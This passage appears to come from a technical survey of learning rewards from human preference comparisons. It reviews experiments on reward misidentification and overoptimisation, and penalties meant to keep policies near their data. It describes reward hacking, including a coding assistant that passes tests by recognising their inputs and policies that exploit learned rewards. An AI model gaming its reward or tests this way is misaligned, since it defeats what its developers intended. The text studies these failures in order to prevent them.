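| Share of comparisons that pair the odd response with the usual one | 10,000 comparisons | 1,000,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 0.2% | 0.48 | 0.05 |
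| 0.002% | Usually no such pair | 0.48 |
| None | No estimate | No estimate |

With 10,000 comparisons, the last two rows usually look the same to the developers, who can't tell from their records whether more data of the same sort would eventually settle the question. In both cases, the learned reward for the odd response comes from how the network generalises.

Optimisation takes a policy into both kinds of region because the learned reward can be far too high there, and the policy goes wherever that reward is highest. Demonstrations give some protection. If the demonstrator is optimal, then under every reward that fits her behaviour, entering a region she avoids is no better than staying out. This protects an agent that plans perfectly in the same environment, but not one that enters the region by mistake or starts inside it.

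Comparisons offer no such protection, because a judge's answers give no information about options that nobody compared. Suppose all the replies to the professor in the data are in prose. The reward model will still score a reply in verse, and if it scores verse above a polite reply in prose, the trained model will write to the professor in verse. A million more comparisons of prose replies would not correct this. If one comparison in 100,000 included verse, however, a million would contain about ten such comparisons. If the true reward for verse is lower by 2, those ten would usually be enough to rank it below prose, though the estimated difference would have a standard error of about 1.

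## Experiments in which a learned reward misleads the policy

The examples so far were small enough to check by hand. With a neural network, nobody knows in advance which situations the learned reward will get wrong, so experimenters usually choose the target reward themselves. A program compares attempts using that target in place of a human judge, a network learns a reward from the comparisons, and the experimenters calculate how much target reward the trained policy earns. Such experiments can't show what happens when real judges depart from the assumed behavioural model.

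These failures differ from those in which a policy exploits a flaw in a hand-written reward. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for each piece of litter it picks up might learn to empty the bin and start again, and a coding assistant rewarded for passing automatic tests might write a program that only recognises the test inputs. Nobody inferred these rewards from data, so they involve neither ambiguity nor distribution mismatch in the sense used here, and the remedy is to rewrite the formula or the tests. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes its work in the same way from Pan and colleagues' earlier study of hand-written rewards.

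### High test accuracy and poor behaviour

Tien and colleagues used three simulated robot arms: one has to move its tip to a target, one has to feed a person with a spoon, and one has to scratch an itch on a person's arm. For each task they took a well-trained policy, made it act at random between 0% and 100% of the time, and recorded 324 trajectories. They labelled all 52,326 pairs of these, always preferring the trajectory with the higher target return, and fitted a neural network to the labels. They tested it on 1,770 pairs from 60 other trajectories.

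In each cell with two numbers, the first is for the policy trained on the learned reward and the second is for a policy trained on the target reward.

| Task | Test accuracy | Learned return | Target return | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 | 10% / 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 277.2 / 124.0 | −27.4 / 128.9 | 60% / 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47.2 / 248.4 | 1% / 97% |

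In all three tasks the learned reward is higher for the bad policy than for the good one, so the problem is the reward and not the reinforcement learning. The reverse is true for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. With the largest dataset, the learned return was 816 for the good policy and only 191 for the policy trained on the learned reward, so better policy training would probably have helped.

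The feeding robot shows how a reward can be so accurate and still fail. In most of the recorded trajectories the spoon approaches the mouth from the front. The target reward falls with the distance between spoon and mouth, but the learned reward falls with the signed difference, which becomes negative behind the mouth. In simplified form:

| Position of the spoon | Minus the distance | Minus the signed difference |
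|---|---|---|
| 10 cm in front of the mouth | −10 | −10 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 |
| 10 cm behind the mouth | −10 | 10 |

Comparisons of spoons in front of the face fit both columns equally well. The trained robot moves the spoon towards the back of the person's head. The reaching arm folds up and spins because high speed was slightly correlated with high reward in the data, and spinning produces speeds far beyond those in the recordings.

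The recordings include random movements and contain states on both sides of the mouth, though very unevenly, so this is better described as mismatch. It would be pure ambiguity if no recorded spoon had ever passed the mouth. More data of the same kind helped, but not reliably. Going from 780 comparisons to 52,326 raised the success rate from 6% to 60% in feeding but only from 4% to 10% in reaching, where the target return fell from −13.3 to −42.7. The increase in data is also smaller than it looks, since 67 times as many comparisons came from only eight times as many trajectories.

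Tien and colleagues chose tasks that exhibit the problem, so their results don't show how common it is.

### What makes the learned reward worse

They then varied one factor at a time, starting with distractor features, which are inputs that have no effect on the target reward. For the reaching arm, these include joint angles and speeds. Removing them greatly improved the arm's policy, and performance fell almost linearly as the number of distractors rose. Removing distractors didn't help the feeding robot, because the feature that misled it, the spoon's position relative to the mouth, does affect the target reward.

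Imperfect judges also made the policies much worse, even though test accuracy stayed high. Tien and colleagues simulated a judge who follows the Bradley-Terry model, one who gives less weight to the early part of a trajectory, one who skips pairs in which both trajectories are poor, and one who answers wrongly 10% of the time. The Bradley-Terry judge changed only about 3% of the labels. These results are consistent with the theorem of Skalse and colleagues that a noisy judge reveals more than one who makes no errors, because the theorem assumes unlimited comparisons of every possible trajectory.

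A larger reward network didn't reliably help either. The EPIC distance, which ignores harmless differences between rewards, shows why a test on recorded data can miss both problems. The table gives the distance from the target reward, first on situations in the training data and then on those the policy encountered while learning.

| Learned reward | Distance on the training data | Distance during policy training |
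|---|---|---|
| Error-free labels | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| Noisy labels | 0.136 | 0.164 |
| Smaller network | 0.233 | 0.598 |
| Larger network | 0.210 | 0.707 |

Noisy labels and a larger network each made the learned reward match the target more closely on the data but less closely where the policy went. This is direct evidence of distribution mismatch, although the differences between noisy and error-free labels are small and come from only three runs.

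A different failure occurred when the inputs to the feeding reward left out the food. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled what was on it, and succeeded 4% of the time. A policy trained on the target reward with the same limited inputs succeeded 99% of the time, so the failure came from the learned reward. More comparisons can't fix this, because the learned reward has to give a full spoon and an empty one the same score if its other inputs are the same. When the inputs included the food, the success rate in this comparison was 97%, compared with 60% in the main experiment, which suggests that the outcome depends heavily on the details of the set-up.

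In the scratching task, the network had all the information it needed, but it failed to infer whether the robot had scratched from positions and forces. Adding an input that directly indicates scratching greatly improved the policy. Neither ambiguity nor mismatch fully explains this result, which also depends on what a network of this size can easily learn.

Tien and colleagues briefly tried two remedies. Penalizing the policy for leaving the data made matters worse, and the policy still performed poorly after fifty rounds of new comparisons that included the latest policy's behaviour.

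### Training a new policy on a finished reward

The method of Christiano and colleagues trains the policy and the reward together. The policy may do well because it was trained on a series of rewards, each adequate for the stage it had reached. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested the final reward alone by freezing it and training a new policy on it from scratch. Anyone reusing a reward with a better algorithm or a different agent would also have to train a new policy this way.

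The first experiment used HalfCheetah. A program compared 2,000 pairs of 50-step clips over 50 rounds, and the original policy trained for a total of 1 to 8 million steps. Ten rewards were learned for each training length, and five new policies were trained on each reward. Longer training made the original policy better and the new policies worse, although the number of comparisons stayed the same.

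The likely reason is that nearly all the clips show good running after 8 million steps of practice, whereas after 1 million they range from poor to good. A reward that ranks fast gaits correctly may give no useful guidance to a new policy that can't yet run. This is also distribution mismatch, but here the unfamiliar behaviour is worse than the behaviour in the clips instead of apparently better. McKinney and colleagues present this explanation as a hypothesis, and they found that extra practice did not harm the new policies in a small grid world.

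A second experiment used a grid of 400 cells, divided by a wall into an inside and an outside half with a narrow gap between them. The agent earned its reward by staying inside. The original policies mostly did so, which left little data about the outside. When McKinney and colleagues calculated near-optimal policies for the finished rewards, some were much better than the originals, but almost as many were much worse and earned close to nothing. The learned reward had given some outside cells a higher value than any inside cell. Poor training can't explain these failures, because the new policies were calculated rather than learned by trial and error. Averaging five learned rewards removed the failures in this environment.

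The problem is ambiguity in cells that no clip shows and mismatch in cells that a few clips show. McKinney and colleagues acknowledge that neither environment is much like a real task. The target reward for HalfCheetah is close to a simple sum of speed and effort.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) later ran the same check on flawed rewards that it had corrected with preferences. New policies trained on the corrected rewards were close to optimal in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. However, the glucose monitoring policy deteriorated when training ran much longer than it had during the repair, so a reward can pass a short retraining test and fail a longer one.

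### A robot arm that starts outside the data

Judges waste a lot of time when they have to wait for a policy to produce new behaviour to compare. *Online Policy Learning from Offline Preferences* (Zhang, Bao and Kashima, 2024) studied collecting all the comparisons beforehand, using existing recordings. In one of its tasks, Pusher, a simulated robot arm pushes a cylinder to a marked spot.

Ten partly trained policies supplied 50 trajectories. In a second version, only the five weakest policies supplied them. A program took a 30-step clip from each trajectory and compared all 1,225 pairs of clips under the target reward. The standard method then fitted a reward to these comparisons and trained a new policy on it. In the table, 0 is the return of a random policy and 1 is that of a fully trained one.

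| | Weakest policies only | Weak and middling policies |
|---|---|---|
| The recordings themselves | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Policy trained on the learned reward | −4.23 | −5.26 |
| Policy trained with the proposed remedy | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Policy trained on the target reward | 0.93 | 0.93 |

The robot performed far worse than random when trained on the learned reward. In the recordings, the arm is usually close to the cylinder, but a new policy starts by waving it around far from the cylinder. Zhang and colleagues ranked trajectories from early training by learned return and by target return, and the two rankings agreed poorly. Better recordings didn't help, because they don't show how a new policy moves the arm either.

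Their remedy adds "virtual preferences". The software pairs a step from the recordings with a step from the agent's behaviour and labels the recorded one as preferred, without consulting a judge. The learned reward therefore keeps changing as the agent does, and it decreases for any unfamiliar behaviour the agent discovers.

The automatic answer is reasonable while the agent is a beginner but wrong once it outperforms the recordings. Without a correction, the method reached only 0.39 with the weakest recordings, about the level of the recordings themselves. Zhang and colleagues therefore estimate the probability $q$ that an automatic answer is right. If $\Delta$ is the learned reward of the recorded step minus that of the agent's step, the model of the answer becomes

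$$P(\text{recorded step preferred}) = \frac{q}{1+e^{-\Delta}} + \frac{1-q}{1+e^{\Delta}}.$$

When $q$ is 1, this is the Bradley-Terry model. When $q$ is one half, the probability is one half for any $\Delta$, so the answer does not affect the reward. This correction raised the result from 0.39 to 0.71.

With the weakest recordings, the full method beat the standard one in six of seven tasks. With 300 comparisons instead of 1,225, it was worse in three of the seven. Zhang and colleagues also tested it on four datasets with human preferences, where it beat the standard method on three, but a rival that relies more on imitation outperformed the full method on three of the four.

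The Pusher result is a clear case of mismatch, and partly of ambiguity, since some of the beginner's positions may never occur in recordings of these policies. But the comparisons cover only 50 short clips, so the experiment can't show how much of the failure would remain with thousands of clips from the same policies.

### Overoptimisation in language models

Overoptimisation is further training that raises the learned reward while the target reward falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of it for language models. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the target. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses without error. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels and optimised a language model against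 each.

They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, without a KL penalty in most runs. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the language model writes $n$ responses and the software returns the one with the highest learned reward. In both cases the target reward first rose and then fell. Let $d$ be the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the initial policy. The curves that fitted best were

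$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that differ between the two methods. Larger values of $\alpha$ mean a faster rise, and larger values of $\beta$ an earlier fall. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak of the first curve at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$, with a height of $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$. The second peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, with a height of $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$.

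For best-of-$n$ sampling, the divergence is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.2, the target reward peaks at $d = 2.5$, a divergence of 6.25, which takes about 1,400 responses to reach. If a better reward model halved $\beta$, the peak would be twice as high, but reaching it would take about 200 billion responses, too many to sample in practice. Gao and colleagues fitted their best-of-$n$ curve to results for up to 1,000 responses, and it still predicted the target reward well when they tested it on up to 60,000.

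Larger reward models did better. In reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ hardly depended on the reward model's size, while $\beta$ fell smoothly as the size grew, so the peak came later and was higher. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size were little better than chance. Quadrupling the number of comparisons improved results, but training on the same comparisons four times did not. A larger policy gained less from training but peaked at about the same divergence, though the experiments covered only two policy sizes.

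The target reward can fall instead of levelling off if the learned reward has larger errors for rarer responses, as in the earlier example with 10 common and 100 rare responses. Independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the target reward can't produce a fall. With such noise, a response that scores 4 above average has an expected target reward 2 above average, so a higher score still means a better response on average. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to behaviour outside the reward model's training data. They give the example of length, which may go with quality in the data but not in the very long answers that optimisation produces.

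That makes the result evidence of mismatch, although attributing the fall to unfamiliar responses is an interpretation, because the study didn't measure their effect separately. The target was itself a reward model of the same general design as the learned ones, so the study can't show how far a policy trained this way departs from what people want.

Overoptimization also occurs in methods that don't train a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve describing overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits methods such as DPO, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the target reward.

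### How much more comparisons help

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They start from a stylised model in which the target rewards of possible responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. A fraction $p$ of all responses suits any given prompt. With $M$ comparisons and a divergence of at most $K$, they prove that no policy can improve on the average response by more than

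$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

The part with $M$ arises because a dataset of $M$ comparisons contains at most $2M$ different responses, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt. The data carry no information about other responses, so choosing one of them gains nothing on average. The policy can do no better than pick the best of the $2pM$, and the largest of $N$ normal draws exceeds the average by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$. The limit in this model therefore comes from ambiguity about responses that nobody compared. Real reward models generalise to new responses, which this model represents only crudely through $p$.

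To test the formula, they used a target reward model with 70 billion parameters and trained models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters as the learned rewards. They varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and picked the best of up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For each dataset, they recorded the highest target reward across all numbers of responses. For the smallest model, a straight line in $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in this highest reward, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$.

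If the formula holds, repeating the improvement seen between 600 and 300,000 comparisons would take about 1.2 billion comparisons. But a line in $\ln M$, which implies 150 million, fitted almost as well for the smallest model, at 99.0%. The advantage of $\sqrt{\ln M}$ was clearer for the two larger models. When the labels followed the Bradley-Terry model, which reversed about a third of them, the fits were slightly looser, and $\ln M$ fitted marginally better for the smallest model.

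Aouad and colleagues only selected or reweighted responses from a fixed language model. They didn't test their formula by training a policy, which can move much further from the data.

### Do benchmark scores predict the trained policy?

Developers usually choose a reward model by its score on a benchmark, a fixed set of responses with known right answers. RewardBench was the first widely used benchmark of this kind. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the quality of the policies trained on those models.

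*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, with 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users. It covers factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, relevance and questions with several right answers. For most prompts, the reward model must score the one good response above three others, so random guessing gets 25%. The best of more than 100 reward models reached 84.1%, and models typically scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench.

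These scores predicted the results of best-of-$n$ sampling well, but for reinforcement learning they were helpful but not sufficient. A high-scoring reward model could still lead to a much worse policy if it was built from a different family of language models than the policy. Malik and colleagues therefore advise against simply choosing the top-ranked reward model.

It makes sense that best-of-$n$ sampling is easier to predict, because choosing the best of 16 responses makes any given response at most 16 times as probable as before. The ratio to the original policy in the coverage bound from the previous section is therefore at most 16. Reinforcement learning has no built-in limit on this ratio.

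A larger reward model does not necessarily produce a better policy. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with several reward models. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general helpfulness, the policy scored 41.2 with a 72-billion-parameter reward model and 48.6 with a 7-billion-parameter one. On Arena-Hard, a harder benchmark, four of the five existing reward models lowered the policy's score from its initial 42.3. The comparison was meant to promote a new reward model, which performed best, so an independent replication would be useful.

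*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) reports the most direct test so far. Its reward models are language models that read two stories and write down which is better, some answering at once and others reasoning first. Raychev and colleagues trained small judges to reproduce the choices of a 32-billion-parameter judge on human-written stories. The larger judge had been trained on votes for stories on Reddit, and it agreed with 79% of the votes on new pairs. They then used each smaller judge to train a policy, which kept writing new pairs of stories for the judge to compare.

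The judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate on the fixed test at every size, but the judges that answered immediately produced the better policy in seven of eight matched comparisons, measured by peak Elo rating from the target judge. When the judges and policy had 4 billion parameters each, the policy trained with the immediate judge peaked at 961, and the policy trained with the reasoning judge peaked at 803 and then fell to 501 by step 460. On the usual Elo scale, that drop means the target judge would prefer the story from the earlier, peak policy about 85% of the time.

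Training raised the reasoning judge's accuracy from 60% to 83%. But by step 460, the policy that learned from the untrained judge was rated higher (542) than the policy that learned from the trained one (501). Increasing the judge's size generally helped, even when the judge was already larger than the policy.

A more accurate judge can do more harm. Suppose one judge errs only when a good, plain story is paired with a bad, ornate one, and it always picks the ornate story in these pairs, which make up 10% of the test set. Another judge picks the worse story at random 20% of the time, whatever the style. The first judge scores 90% and the second 80%, but the first judge's errors all favor ornate writing, so the policy learns to write that way. The second judge's errors favor no particular style and mostly cancel out over many comparisons.

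Raychev and colleagues' experiment suggests a distribution mismatch, because the judges learned from stories by people and then had to compare stories by a changing policy. It doesn't show that reasoning makes a judge worse, since the two types of judge were also trained differently. The target judge has the same weakness as the others because it also learned only from human-written stories. It was trained like the judges that answer immediately, so it may share some of their preferences. A smaller follow-up with a different judge as the target was inconclusive.

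## Keeping the policy near the data

If a learned reward is reliable only where there are data, one remedy is to keep the policy there. The usual method is a KL penalty, but it has known weaknesses, and researchers have proposed stricter or more selective alternatives. All of these methods can also limit a policy's improvement when the learned reward is right.

### The KL penalty and the odd response

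The derivation of DPO showed that the best policy for a given KL penalty multiplies each reference probability by the exponential of reward over penalty weight. For one prompt and the learned reward, this is

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\hat r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\hat r(y)/\beta}.$$

In the odd-response example, the reference policy is the data distribution, which gives the odd response with probability 0.001. The learned rewards are 1 for the odd response and 0.8 for the usual one, so the penalised policy multiplies the odds of the odd response by $e^{0.2/\beta}$.

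| Penalty weight $\beta$ | Probability of the odd response | KL divergence | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.007 | 0.008 | 0.006 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 0.03 | 0.44 | 2.4 | 0.35 |
| 0.02 | 0.96 | 6.4 | 0.77 |

A weight of 0.1 makes the error nearly harmless, while a weight of 0.02 hardly helps. The right weight depends on the size of the error, which the developers don't know. If the learned reward for the odd response were 2 instead of 1, its probability would rise to 0.99 even with a weight of 0.1.

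The penalty also doesn't depend on how many comparisons support a reward. Two responses with the same reference probability receive the same penalty, even if judges have compared one of them ten thousand times and the other never.

### When a small divergence is enough

Song and colleagues prove a regret bound for training with a KL penalty under two conditions. First, the learned reward must stay between $-R'$ and $R'$. The trained policy's divergence from the reference policy is then at most $2R'/\beta$, because it scores at least as well on the penalised objective as the reference policy, whose penalty is zero. Second, no policy within that divergence may make any response more than $C$ times as probable as the reference policy does. Under these conditions, the regret on the penalised objective is at most proportional to $C\sqrt{\epsilon}$, where $\epsilon$ is the average squared error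 of the learned reward under the reference policy.

But a small divergence still allows an enormous $C$. Suppose a response has a reference probability of $10^{-12}$, and a policy gives it 1% of the time but otherwise behaves like the reference policy. The divergence is only about 0.22, even though the response has become ten billion times as probable. Song and colleagues conjecture that the KL penalty therefore can't guarantee good results when the data is only known to cover the best policy.

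Another weakness of DPO is that its training applies the penalty only to responses in the data. Suppose the best policy is polite with probability 0.88 and brusque with probability 0.12, and the reference policy never writes verse. A policy that multiplies both probabilities by 0.9 predicts the same preferences, because their ratio is the same, but it can write verse the other 10% of the time, which makes its divergence from the reference policy infinite. Song and colleagues prove that this can happen even if DPO's implicit reward is almost exactly right on the data.

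Their remedy, Hybrid Preference Optimization, adds a KL penalty measured on fresh responses from the current policy. This requires no new judgements. When they trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model to write summaries, the divergence fell from 44.9 with DPO to 27.1, and the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 42.2% to 46.4%.

### Heavy-tailed errors

A large increase in one response's probability does limited harm if the reward errors are bounded. In the example with the divergence of 0.22, an error of 1 on the rare response adds 0.01 to the expected learned reward, while an error of a million adds 10,000.

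Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, worked out when such errors make the KL penalty ineffective. Let $\bar F(x)$ be the probability that a response from the reference policy has a learned reward above $x$. The reward distribution is heavy-tailed if $\bar F$ falls more slowly than any exponential, meaning that $e^{ax}\bar F(x)$ grows without limit for every $a > 0$. In that case, there are policies with arbitrarily high average learned reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy.

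To construct one, choose a high threshold $t$ and raise the total probability of all responses scoring above it to $c/t$. Each of these responses scores more than $t$, so the average reward rises by about $c$ or more. The divergence is at most about

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\ln\frac{1}{\bar F(t)}.$$

With a heavy tail, $\ln(1/\bar F(t))$ is smaller than $at$ for any $a > 0$ once $t$ is large enough. The divergence is then below $ac$, and since $a$ can be arbitrarily small, the divergence approaches zero as $t$ grows. The table compares a heavy tail, $\bar F(x) = x^{-3}$, with an exponential one, $\bar F(x) = e^{-x}$, using $c = 10$.

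| Threshold $t$ | Probability of exceeding it | Divergence, heavy tail | Divergence, exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, a policy can eventually gain at least 10 in learned reward with almost no penalty, because it behaves like the reference policy nearly all the time. If the target reward has a light tail, the policy therefore gets no more of it than the reference policy. The formula for the best penalised policy also does not apply, because $Z$ is infinite for every $\beta$.

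The penalty works better if the target reward and the error are independent and both light-tailed. If both follow a standard normal distribution, the best policy for a penalty weight of $\beta$ raises the average of each by $1/\beta$, so half of the gain in learned reward is a gain in target reward. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that if the target reward has no upper bound, its average grows without limit as the penalty weight approaches zero.

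Independence between the error and the target reward is essential. In one example from Kwa and colleagues, the target reward is standard normal, and the learned reward is exact except when the target is between −1 and 1. In that range, the learned reward has normal noise with a variance of 4. High scores then come almost entirely from responses in that range with large positive noise, because a noise term of 9 is far more likely than a target reward of 10. Kwa and colleagues say the average target reward of the selected responses is 0 in the limit. The calculation gives 1, but in both cases the average stops rising.

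Kwa and colleagues also examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The rewards looked roughly normally distributed in most tests, though random text gave an ambiguous result for the larger model. A search for high-scoring text found a sequence so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a divergence of 13.35 and raise the reward by less than 0.03. This suggests that heavy tails don't explain the overoptimisation seen in experiments. They suspect that it arises because errors and target reward are not independent.

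Clipping the learned reward to a fixed range removes the heavy tail, but it creates a new error if the target reward is heavy-tailed too. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no incentive to account for the size of huge gains and losses. A bounded reward is also not sufficient, since the rewards in the odd-response example all lie between 0 and 1.

### Chi-squared penalties

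Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, propose a penalty that matches the way reward errors grow. It uses the average ratio between the two policies' probabilities, taken over the responses that the new policy produces:

$$C_\pi = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

This is the chi-squared divergence up to a constant and a scale. Let $e(y)$ be the error of the learned reward and $\epsilon$ the square root of the average of $e(y)^2$ under the reference policy. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

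$$\big|\hat J(\pi) - J(\pi)\big| \ \le\ \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\,|e(y)| \ \le\ \epsilon\sqrt{C_\pi}.$$

For the policy that always gives the odd response, $C_\pi$ is 1,000 and $\epsilon$ is 0.032, so the limit is 1, which is exactly how much the learned reward overrates the policy.

The product $\epsilon\sqrt{C_\pi}$ is never more than $\frac{\beta}{2}C_\pi + \frac{\epsilon^2}{2\beta}$, whatever the value of $\beta$. Therefore

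$$J(\pi) \ \ge\ \hat J(\pi) - \frac{\beta}{2}C_\pi - \frac{\epsilon^2}{2\beta}.$$

The last term doesn't depend on the policy. Maximising learned reward minus a chi-squared penalty thus maximises a lower limit on the target reward. The resulting policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies, for any other policy $\pi^*$,

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \ \le\ \beta\,C_{\pi^*} + \frac{\epsilon^2}{\beta}.$$

The bound for plain maximisation of the learned reward also depended on how well the data cover the chosen policy, and that coverage can be very poor. Here only the coverage of $\pi^*$ matters, so the trained policy competes with every policy that the data cover well.

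Under the chi-squared penalty, a response's probability rises linearly with its reward instead of exponentially. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the weight is 0.1, a response can become about 22,000 times as probable under the KL penalty, but only about 11 times as probable under the chi-squared penalty. In the odd-response example, with a weight of 0.02, the odd response has a probability of 0.96 under the KL penalty and 0.011 under the chi-squared penalty. A larger KL weight would give the same reduction, so this example alone is little evidence for the chi-squared penalty.

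An example by Huang and colleagues with four responses is a better comparison, shown here for datasets of 1,000 preference comparisons. The learner knows that one of the two rare responses is worth 1 and the other 0. About 14% of datasets contain neither, so the learner has to guess which is which, and in the case shown it guesses wrong.

| Response | Reference probability | Target reward | Learned reward |
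|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rare and good | 0.0005 | 1 | 0 |
| Rare and bad | 0.0005 | 0 | 1 |
| Poor | 0.499 | 0 | 0 |

No method can reliably find the good rare response, but a method might do as well as always giving the safe one. This table gives the loss relative to that baseline.

| Penalty weight | Loss with KL | Loss with chi-squared |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.013 |
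| 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 0.067 | 0.002 |
| 0.3 | 0.081 | 0.042 |

A low KL weight lets the policy choose the bad rare response, and a high one leaves too much probability on the poor response. Even the best KL weight gives a loss of 0.030, compared with 0.001 for the best chi-squared weight. Huang and colleagues use a more elaborate example to prove that no KL weight avoids the problem in general.

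Huang and colleagues' algorithm makes one small change to DPO, replacing the logarithm of the probability ratio $z$ with $z + \ln z$, which combines the two penalties. The full guarantee assumes Bradley-Terry judges and contains a factor of $e^{2R}$, where $R$ is the range of the target reward. For a range of 5, this factor is about 22,000, so the guarantee can require an impractical amount of data. The best weight also depends on unknown quantities, and they leave open how to choose it from data.

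In a task with many steps, the penalty's effect also depends on which distributions it compares. Suppose a delivery robot's reference policy turns left at one junction 1% of the time, and its new policy turns left there 99% of the time. Averaged over 100 steps, the divergence between their actions is only 0.045, yet the new policy spends most of its time in streets the reference policy rarely visited. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) therefore applies the chi-squared penalty to visitation distributions and proves that this improves the target reward under its definition of a flawed reward. In its experiments, penalising visitation worked better than penalising actions in every environment. The chi-squared version was also less sensitive to the choice of weight than the KL version and often earned more target reward. The experiments used rewards known to be exploitable, so they tested the penalty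 but not how well a reward can be learned from people.

### Pessimism with a confidence set

The chi-squared penalty is a form of pessimism based only on how rarely the reference policy produces a response. Zhu and colleagues instead base their penalty on the features of the compared responses, which can be much more precise if the reward is a weighted sum of those features.

The learner first fits the weights $\hat\theta$ as usual. It then forms a confidence set, which contains all the weights that the data haven't made implausible:

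$$\|\theta - \hat\theta\|_\Sigma \le f, \qquad f \text{ proportional to } \sqrt{\frac{d + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

As before, $d$ is the number of features, $n$ the number of comparisons and $\Sigma$ the matrix that records how the compared pairs differed. The true weights lie in the set with probability at least $1-\delta$. Next, the learner finds the lowest reward that any weights in the set would give each option. Comparisons determine only differences, so it measures rewards from a baseline with features $v$. For an option with features $\phi$, the lower estimate is

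$$\hat\theta\cdot(\phi - v) \;-\; f\sqrt{(\phi - v)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\phi - v)}.$$

Finally, it picks the option with the highest lower estimate. (If $\Sigma$ has no inverse, Zhu and colleagues add a small constant to its diagonal.)

The guarantee takes three steps to prove. The chosen option is at least as good as its lower estimate, its lower estimate is at least as high as that of the best option, and the best option's lower estimate falls short of its true value by at most twice the subtracted term. The regret is therefore at most

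$$2f\sqrt{(\phi^* - v)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\phi^* - v)},$$

where $\phi^*$ contains the features of the best option. The data need to cover only the difference between the best option and the baseline. Zhu and colleagues also prove that, for a given level of coverage, no method can improve on this in the worst case by more than a constant factor.

In the four-option problem where the usual fit fails, judges compared A with B almost every time and B with C once. This example uses 10,000 comparisons, C as the baseline and $f = 4/\sqrt{n} = 0.04$, which is smaller than the theorem requires but large enough for illustration.

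| Option | Target reward | Learned reward | Subtracted term | Lower estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.9 | 1.46 | 4.00 | −2.54 |
| B | −1 | 1.36 | 4.00 | −2.64 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

The method correctly chooses D, which no judge has seen. With only 100 comparisons, the subtracted term for D would be 0.4, and the method would choose C instead.

The result depends on the baseline. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common features in the data as a rule of thumb. Here those belong to B, which appears in every comparison. Measured from B, A's lower estimate is 0.06, while those of C and D are far below zero because a single comparison links them to B. The method would then choose A, with a regret of 1. This is consistent with the theorem, which limits regret to about 8 with this baseline. Pessimism makes the policy unlikely to be worse than the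 baseline, so a poor baseline gives little protection.

Computing the exact confidence set for a large neural network is impractical. Zhu and colleagues regard penalties that keep a language model near its reference policy as a substitute, and say their analysis gives a rationale for these penalties. Huang and Song and their colleagues think the KL penalty is too weak to be a substitute.

### Ensembles of reward models

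An ensemble replaces the confidence set with several reward models, trained from different random starting points or on different samples of the data. The policy can then maximise their lowest score, or their average score minus a penalty for disagreement. This approach relies on the models agreeing where the data are good and disagreeing elsewhere.

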